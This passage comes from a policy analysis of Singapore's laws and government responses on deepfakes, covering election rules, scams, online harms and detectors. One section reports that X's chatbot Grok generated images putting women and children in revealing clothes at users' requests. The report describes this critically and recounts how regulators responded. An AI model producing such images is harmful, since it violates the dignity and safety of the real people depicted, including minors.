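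Relying on the candidate means that a politician caught on a genuine recording could falsely call it a deepfake and have it taken down, which researchers call the "liar's dividend". The technical check is one protection against this, though He Ting Ru noted that even experts now disagree about whether some content is real. The other is the penalty for lying, which is severe for a politician.

| Who | What they did | Maximum penalty |
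|---|---|---|
| Social media company | Failed to comply with an order | S$1 million fine |
| Anyone else | Failed to comply with an order | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in jail, or both |
| Anyone | Published banned content | S$1,000 fine, 12 months in jail, or both |
| Candidate | Knowingly made a false declaration | S$2,000 fine, a bar on standing for election, and possible loss of the seat |

Someone who shared a fake has a defence if they can prove they neither knew nor had reason to think it was false.

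Candidates may also stay silent when a fake helps them. The MP Louis Ng raised this problem, according to *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections* (Chin, 2024). Teo replied that rival candidates and members of the public can ask for a review. The Returning Officer would still ask the candidate shown in the content for a declaration, but could act without one if other reliable evidence proved the content false.

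### The wider bans Teo turned down

Joan Pereira, an MP from Teo's party, asked about a temporary ban on all political deepfakes. South Korea forbids AI-generated campaign videos for 90 days before an election, and its election commission had taken down 388 deepfakes. Teo said the government had considered such a ban and decided it was unnecessary, because there is nothing inherently wrong with using AI to improve, for example, the background of a campaign video. Without a ban, parties in Singapore can use AI honestly, but officials must judge whether a video is false and believable as well as whether someone manipulated it.

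Two other MPs, Zhulkarnain Abdul Rahim and Vikram Nair, wanted the law to cover people other than candidates, such as influencers shown endorsing someone. Teo asked how influential a person would have to be, and who would decide. People can also become prominent halfway through a campaign. She preferred to rely on the people depicted to deny the fakes themselves.

The law could avoid the difficulty of measuring influence by covering any real person whom a fake shows supporting or attacking a candidate. Teo's later examples suggest that the gap in the current law matters. In her July 2025 speech, she described manipulated videos from India's 2024 election in which Bollywood stars seemed to criticise government policies and endorse rival parties. ELIONA would not cover similar videos in Singapore unless they also showed a candidate.

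The ban starts when the government issues the writ, the formal order for an election, and ends when polling closes. He Ting Ru and Yip Hon Weng argued that deceptive content can sway voters well before an election begins. Teo agreed with their concern but said that Singapore cannot count back a set number of days from polling day, because nobody knows the date until the writ is issued. She promised a code of practice for social media companies to cover the time outside the ban.

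That is a good argument against a 90-day rule. A law could still protect sitting MPs all year, since everyone knows who they are, but a permanent ban would restrict far more political speech.

Even within the election period, the law protects prospective candidates before Nomination Day only if they pay their deposit and let the Elections Department publish their names. A party that keeps a new candidate secret to surprise its rivals must therefore leave that person unprotected until Nomination Day.

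### News, appeals and fines

He Ting Ru objected mainly to the exemption for authorised news agencies. She said outlets should not need to reproduce a banned clip to report the facts, and that people who only skim headlines and pictures might mistake the clip for real news. Teo said she was "slightly puzzled" because He Ting Ru had also called for short educational videos, which would probably have to show such content. Teo added that news outlets already reprint images of scams to warn readers.

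Teo was right that people learn to spot fakes partly by seeing them. But she did not answer He's question about what would happen to an outlet that spread a fake by mistake. The exemption also favours established media. A blogger who reposts a clip to debunk it knows it is fake, so the defence for innocent sharing would not help. The blogger would have to mark the clip as fake so clearly that nobody could believe it, or hope that the government used its power to add exemptions.

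He also worried about the exemption for private messages, since the Slovak recording had spread on Telegram. Teo replied that large groups that anyone can join do not count as private. For other groups, the Returning Officer would consider how many people could see the content and how they knew each other. A fake could still spread widely through hundreds of family chats, but policing those would mean reading people's private messages.

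When MPs asked about wrongful removals, Teo said that people could send evidence to the Returning Officer and then apply to the courts for judicial review. With only nine days of campaigning, a court could easily rule only after the vote. Yip and others wanted assurance that orders would be impartial, and Teo replied that the same rules protect every candidate. The rules are even-handed, but the Prime Minister appoints the Returning Officer, according to International IDEA's *Singapore Parliamentary Elections, 3 May 2025*. Teo's promise to notify the public of every order against a deepfake is therefore an important safeguard.

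On fines, He asked whether S$1 million was enough to make trillion-dollar companies comply. Teo replied that the sum matched fines under other Singapore laws and that a conviction would also hurt a platform's reputation. Consistency with other laws doesn't show that the amount is high enough. Her point about reputation is stronger, though it depends on the platform caring what Singaporeans think of it.

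### The first test, in May 2025

The law took effect in January 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads*. The government called an election on 15 April, and Singapore voted on 3 May. CNA found 73 AI-made videos about the election on TikTok in the first five days, compared with 64 in the month before, according to The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025). The rate rose from about two a day to nearly fifteen just as the ban began to apply.

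Most of these videos were probably legal. Some showed politicians in football kit or a Wonder Woman costume. CNA counted 11 that might break the law, seven of them featuring Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The most widely circulated had more than 70,000 plays and combined an AI-made portrait of Wong with a computer voice in Thai. Its caption correctly stated that Parliament had been dissolved, which seems unlikely to help or harm anyone's electoral chances.

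The government does not appear to have announced any order against a deepfake. On 25 April it did publicise orders of another kind, in which regulators told Meta to block Facebook posts by three foreigners, including two Malaysian politicians (MHA (2025), a joint statement by the Ministry of Home Affairs and the Elections Department). ELIONA seems to have helped, because the same Bill extended the Returning Officer's power to issue such orders to cover election advertising by foreigners, a change that got little attention in the debate.

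The 2024 law did not cover the best-known deepfake of the campaign because of the gap that Zhulkarnain and Nair had identified. On the day the election period began, former president Halimah Yacob said she had filed a police report over a video that showed her making "negative statements" about the government, according to Mothership's *Ex-president Halimah Yacob says video of her making 'negative statements' about govt* (2025). Halimah was not a candidate, so a video of her alone did not violate the 2024 rules, although International IDEA describes it as a violation. She publicly denied the video, as Teo had recommended. Her denial made the news, but a less famous person's might not have.

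Other manipulation did not need deepfakes. International IDEA also cites more than 900 fake Facebook accounts that had posted over 5,000 comments by late April. ELIONA does not cover written comments that only praise or attack a candidate. In September 2025 the ministry told He Ting Ru that it had made no removal requests over inauthentic accounts, but had worked with Meta, which acted against some of them (MDDI (2025)).

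That July, Teo said Singaporeans had not experienced "a surge in egregious misinformation or malicious synthetic content", and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voiceovers. She did not attribute this to the law or say how many complaints or orders there had been.

Voters' accounts broadly fit Teo's. Soon, Pang and Quek (2026), in *Media and Internet Use During General Election 2025*, surveyed 2,071 voters just after the election, and 64.3% said they had rarely or never come across AI-manipulated content. The researchers suggested that there may have been little abuse, that ELIONA may have deterred it, or that voters may have failed to recognise fakes. The last possibility is serious because, in a government survey Teo cited in her July speech, only one in four people could tell deepfakes from real videos.

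It is hard to tell whether the law deterred deepfakes or Singapore was lucky, because the election could well have been calm without the law. Elections elsewhere were also quieter than people had feared. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites a count of 215 cases of AI deepfake disinformation across 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, or about four per country.

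The election was somewhat reassuring about overreach, which Yip had feared. People kept making silly videos of ministers, and there is no sign that officials used the law against satire. The election is much weaker evidence about whether the system would work against a convincing fake released the night before polling, when the Returning Officer would have to check it, issue an order and get platforms to act within hours. The Elections Department could make that easier to judge by publishing how many requests candidates filed in 2025, how many it rejected and how long each decision took.

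## Deepfakes, scams and abuse outside elections

The ban on election deepfakes ends when polling closes. At other times, Teo relies on general laws and on duties for online platforms. MDDI has called this approach "outcome-based", because it aims to limit people's exposure to harmful material "regardless of how the content is generated". For example, a scam call that imitates someone's voice is a crime whether or not the caller used AI.

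### Scams that nobody counts

In February 2024 Christopher de Souza asked Teo what rules dealt with deepfakes in scams and fraud. The written reply, MCI (2024), mainly cited the Online Criminal Harms Act (OCHA), which Parliament had passed in July 2023. The Act lets the government order platforms to keep suspected scam accounts and content from reaching users in Singapore. The government can also require designated platforms to look for scams instead of waiting for reports.

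MDDI (2026) later explained that officials can issue an order on "suspicion or reason to believe" that someone is preparing a scam. They can therefore act before anyone loses money, and they don't have to prove that a video is fake.

Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?*, described a scam in which a convincing fake of Lawrence Wong joined a Zoom call and thanked the victim for his time. The victim lost US$3.8 million.

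Nobody knows how often this happens. The police answer to the Ministry of Home Affairs rather than to Teo, and the ministry has said repeatedly that the police do not keep count. When de Souza asked for figures in August 2024, the Home Affairs minister, Shanmugam (2024), said in *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Scams* that the police had received some reports but "the number is not high". Melvin Yong asked again in July 2026, about fakes of public figures, businesses and government agencies. Shanmugam (2026) said in *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* that identifying AI content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which may be inconclusive and which an investigation may not need.

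That is sensible for solving a single case, but it makes the policy hard to judge. Without a count, the 2024 statement that the number was not high was an impression, and nobody can check whether it is still true. The police could get a usable estimate by examining a random sample of impersonation scams each year, without slowing down every investigation.

The police say rules they issued in June 2024 helped cut scam cases of all kinds on designated platforms by about 37% between 2024 and 2025, according to otp.sg's *Singapore tightens rules on social media advertisers and messaging platforms*. Some scammers may have moved to other platforms, but a fall of that size is still decent evidence for duties that apply whatever tools scammers use.

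On 17 August 2026 the police issued three codes of practice under OCHA, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice* explains. They cover social media, e-commerce, and messaging and conferencing services. Platforms have until 31 January 2027 to comply, according to Abu Hassan (2026), in *Singapore Enhances Safeguards Against Online Scams, Compliance By End-Jan 2027*. Under the Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Social Media Services* (2026), companies must:

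- find and remove images, video and audio that impersonate a public figure, brand or business with a "verified" account;
- check advertisers' identities against government records, and review every advertisement meant for users in Singapore before it appears;
- act on users' reports of scams within 24 hours;
- report to the authorities each year on what they removed and how quickly they responded.

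The code never mentions AI, but the first duty plainly covers deepfakes. That duty does not cover a cloned voice of the victim's daughter, who probably has no verified account, so the platform would have to catch the fake under its general duty to detect suspected scams. The code also doesn't require anyone to publish the annual reports or to count AI fakes separately, so MPs who ask for numbers in 2027 may get the same answer.

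### The prime minister's false resignation

POFMA is the main law on political falsehoods. A minister can order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and a correction is in the public interest. This power covers statements of fact, such as "the prime minister has resigned", but not opinions, such as "the prime minister should resign". The minister can decide not to act even when both conditions are met.

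In March 2026, Teo defended the government's decision not to issue orders over AI-made videos about Wong. Nearly 300 AI-made videos in Chinese had appeared on YouTube since late 2024 and drawn millions of views, and seven in ten were about Wong, according to The Online Citizen's *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong*. Some claimed that he had fallen from power, or that his predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, was about to dismiss him. The opposition MP Fadli Fawzi asked why the government had issued no order over videos that called Wong's resignation "a foregone conclusion", and whether it would investigate who was behind them.

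Teo's two reasons were that Singaporeans would see that the claims were entirely fabricated, and that YouTube had already removed most of the accounts the government knew about under its own rules on misinformation and spam. She acknowledged that similar videos had since appeared, and said the government would keep working with platforms to review and investigate them.

Teo's point about YouTube is the better one, because removing a video does more to stop it spreading than attaching a correction. Google closed several accounts within 12 hours of hearing about them, but new channels quickly replaced them, and people who had already watched the videos received no correction. POFMA also allows a minister to order the platform itself to carry a correction, which would have avoided the need to find anonymous authors.

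Her other reason, that "most people can tell", is hard to reconcile with her 2024 argument in Parliament that even a very small group of voters should not be misled. More is at stake just before a vote, and it would be impractical for a government to correct every absurd rumour. But this is still a much weaker standard, and it depends on officials knowing what most people can recognise as false.

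In May, Sylvia Lim asked whether the government tested such videos on vulnerable groups before deciding they were obviously fake, and how much public confusion would justify stepping in. MDDI replied that it weighs a range of factors "holistically". It mentioned no tests and no threshold, which suggests it has neither. It accepted that some people are less confident at telling fact from falsehood, and pointed to its digital skills workshops.

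The Online Citizen also objected that ministers had presented POFMA in 2019 as a defence against fake accounts and foreign operations, yet had mostly used it against politicians, independent media and activists. The site has received POFMA orders itself, so it is not neutral, but the contrast is fair. A less sinister explanation is that orders are easier to enforce against identifiable local critics than against anonymous video channels, which can reopen under another name the next day. If so, orders to individual authors work worst against the kind of campaign that AI makes easier to run.

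The government acts more firmly on some subjects than on others. In mid-2026 it blocked 14 posts, mostly in Chinese, that suggested Indians were overrunning Singapore. Goh Pei Ming, a Minister of State for Home Affairs, said firm action was imperative because the posts attacked the country's multiracial foundations and came from abroad, according to *More fake, AI content entering S'pore's online space* (Hamzah, 2026). Treating racial incitement as more urgent than a silly story about the prime minister is defensible.

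But the fakes are getting less silly, and Teo could not so easily say that any Singaporean would see through the later ones. That July, CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported roughly 500 videos with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia and more than 3 million views. Two weeks later, CNA's *Some 260 fake Jack Ma videos spreading falsehoods about Singapore on YouTube* (2026) described clips in which a fake version of the Chinese billionaire mixed falsehoods about the country with praise for it.

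### The code of practice that never came

MDDI's *New Legal Measures to Uphold Integrity of Online Advertising During Elections* (2024) announced that IMDA would write a code of practice requiring social media companies to prevent and counter the abuse of manipulated content. In the October 2024 debate, Teo said that the code would apply "at all times", that the companies had been receptive, and that the ministry aimed to introduce it in 2025. In March 2025, she told MPs that the ministry was still developing it.

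IMDA does not appear to have issued the code. In her March 2026 budget speech, Teo answered concerns about AI and misinformation by talking about libraries, fact-checking and state-funded news media, and did not mention the code. The same day, one of her junior ministers said that the ministry had introduced two online safety codes in three years, one for social media and one for app stores (Mahzam, 2026, *Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam at the Committee of Supply Debate 2026*). In August the MP Alex Yeo asked about compulsory labels for AI-generated and manipulated content, and MDDI (2026) again named only those two codes. MDDI would probably have mentioned a code on manipulated content in that reply if one existed.

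The ministry may have had a good reason to drop or delay the code, but it has not given one publicly. The August 2026 police code partly fills the gap by covering impersonation in scams. According to *TikTok, X warned by IMDA* (Koh, 2026), the social media code defines harmful content as material that is sexual or violent, relates to self-harm, suicide or cyberbullying, or endangers public health. That definition does little against political fakes, such as a video about an invented resignation, which fits none of these categories.

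The delay also weakens Teo's 2024 argument against a longer election ban. She had offered the code in response to MPs who wanted the ban extended, and the period they were worried about still has no such rule.

### Labels and watermarks

MPs have also pressed for ways to identify AI content. A watermark is a signal hidden in an image, video or recording that software can detect. Provenance data, attached to the file, records how someone made and edited it. Cai Yinzhou asked in February 2026 whether IMDA would require watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and MDDI (2026) replied that technical solutions were "still developing". Rachel Ong asked in July whether the government was studying the subject. MDDI (2026) said it was tracking standards and working with the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group with more than 6,000 members.

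Yeo cited Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act when he asked in August. MDDI said it would watch developments abroad and how watermarking and provenance matured, then assess whether to make them compulsory.

The technical objection has some merit. Taking a screenshot removes provenance data, heavy editing can damage a watermark, and someone who runs an open model themselves can switch the watermark off. Labels may even mislead people into assuming that anything unlabelled is real.

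However, Article 50 contains two duties. Companies whose systems generate content must mark it in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Those who use AI to produce a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. Immature technology is a reason to hesitate over the first duty but hardly over the second, because an advertiser can write "made with AI" on a video without any technical standard.

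The EU also legislated before the standards were ready. Its labelling duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Garina (2026) explained in *What the EU's New AI Code of Practice Means for Labeling Deepfakes* that the European Commission was drafting a voluntary code to help companies meet them. Singapore could do the same, though it would lose little by waiting a year to see whether the labels work. The ministry would have a stronger case for waiting if it said what result would persuade it to legislate.

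### "Jane" and the Online Safety Commission

Teo has gone furthest for victims of sexual images. In her March 2025 budget speech, she told MPs about a woman she called Jane. At 18, Jane found a picture of her face on another person's naked body on an image-sharing site, where strangers had reposted it and left insulting comments. The site took down the original when Jane reported it, but left the reposts up. At 29, she still did not know who had made the picture or whether it was online.

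Someone made that picture more than a decade ago, before today's image generators, so it is a good example of why Teo prefers laws that don't depend on the technology. AI has made such pictures much easier to produce, but Jane needed somebody to make the site remove every copy.

Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act (OSRA) on 5 November 2025, according to the Ministry of Law's *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025*. Teo had promised that its commission would open in the first half of 2026, and it opened on 29 June, with a day to spare. The Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026) sets out what a victim can do:

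- Someone in Jane's position can go straight to the commission, free of charge. Victims of online harassment or stalking must first report to the platform and give it 24 hours.
- The commissioner can order the person who posted the image, the administrator of a group or the platform to act, for example by blocking access. Disobeying is a crime.
- A victim who wants to sue can ask the commission to help identify the culprit. A court that finds intimate image abuse must award at least S$5,000 for each image.

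The Act covers 13 kinds of harm, but the commission is starting with five. For now, someone shown in a damaging fake that isn't sexual can go to the commission only if the fake also amounts to one of those five, such as harassment.

Rachel Ong asked in July whether platforms would have to stop people from uploading a banned image again. She suggested hash-matching, in which software turns an image into a digital fingerprint and checks new uploads against it. MDDI (2026) said that an order can cover identical copies found on the platform, but that the commissioner will not prescribe a technology as long as the platform achieves the result. Leaving the choice of technology to platforms is reasonable if the required result includes blocking future uploads, but the ministry did not say that it does. Britain's regulator, Ofcom (2026), had recommended in May that certain sites use hash-matching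 for intimate images.

Orders also apply only to users in Singapore, so a platform can leave the picture up for everyone else, including the victim's relatives and colleagues abroad. Singapore can't easily enforce its law worldwide, but victims should know that an order may not remove the image everywhere.

### Grok and the missing penalty

OSRA helps individual victims after the harm is done. In January 2026, MPs had to consider a system that produced such images on a large scale. Users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make images that put women and children in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, but Singapore did not. IMDA said on 20 January that it was engaging the company, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore in talks with X*.

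He Ting Ru asked in February how many police reports there had been, how many had led to orders against X, what would happen if X disobeyed, and whether the ministry would ban Grok. MDDI (2026) replied that nobody had filed a report in Singapore. It said that X had taken some measures worldwide, including stopping Grok's account on X from producing such pictures, and that IMDA would keep monitoring. It did not answer her questions about enforcement or a ban.

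The lack of police reports is weak evidence that Singaporeans were unharmed, because a woman may not know that a stranger has made a picture of her. The fix was also partial, because image features stayed available on the separate Grok app and website, according to The Star's *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk's Grok despite deepfake controversy* (2026). When Cassandra Lee asked what safeguards the ministry required of the app itself, MDDI (2026) cited duties on X and on app stores. Neither set of duties directly governs what a chatbot produces on its own website.

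In her March budget debate speech, *Speech by He Ting Ru On MDDI*, He Ting Ru (2026) asked what the talks with X had achieved and whether the government had taken any "punitive actions". She noted that Grok had risen into the top 25 free apps in Singapore's Apple store. Teo did not mention Grok in her speech. Mahzam replied for the ministry that it would "not hesitate" to take social media services to task if they broke the code, and that it was studying safeguards for chatbots. Mahzam named no penalty, so the government appears to have taken no punitive action.

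Malaysia was much blunter. Its regulator said it had sent two removal notices to X and Grok's maker, xAI, without result, and that the companies could be liable even though users had requested the images, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026). Talks are cheaper and quicker than a lawsuit, and Singaporeans did benefit from X's changes. But X made them worldwide while other governments were blocking its product, so IMDA's talks may have contributed very little.

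The ministry's record with X is another reason for doubt, because it gave the company little cause to expect a fine over Grok. On 31 March IMDA sent X a letter of caution over child sexual abuse material, a separate matter from Grok. Koh reported that cases linked to Singapore users had risen from 33 to 73 in a year, and that IMDA had warned X about the problem in 2024. IMDA did not fine X, but put it under closer supervision and said a fine of up to S$1 million remained possible.

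### Detectors that outsiders cannot check

In August 2024, He Ting Ru asked how accurately the government's tools could tell real recordings from fakes. MDDI (2024) replied that it doesn't publish accuracy levels, because it constantly updates the tools and malicious actors could exploit the information. People who disagree with a POFMA order over an alleged deepfake can appeal in court.

Lim asked in May 2026 how accurate INDEPTH, a government detector, would have to be before the public could use it. MDDI (2026) said that INDEPTH was for government agencies only and again withheld details of its capabilities. MDDI also had no plans to add real-time risk scores for suspicious media to ScamShield, a government-backed app for checking suspicious calls, messages and links.

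Keeping the detector private is sensible, because a forger with access could test a video on it and keep altering the video until it passed. This is a much weaker reason for hiding how often the detector is wrong.

A detector's error rates matter because most clips are genuine. Suppose officials check 1,000 clips, 20 of them fake, with a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real recordings. It will flag 18 fakes and 49 genuine clips, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false, and officials should treat an alarm as a reason to look further. If the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of real recordings, it will raise about one false alarm, and officials could nearly rely on its alarms.

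The public doesn't know which case is closer to the truth. Officials also use other evidence, but someone who appeals because the government called a genuine recording fake would want to know how often the detector makes that mistake. An outside laboratory could test the tools confidentially and publish only the two error rates, which would help a forger very little.
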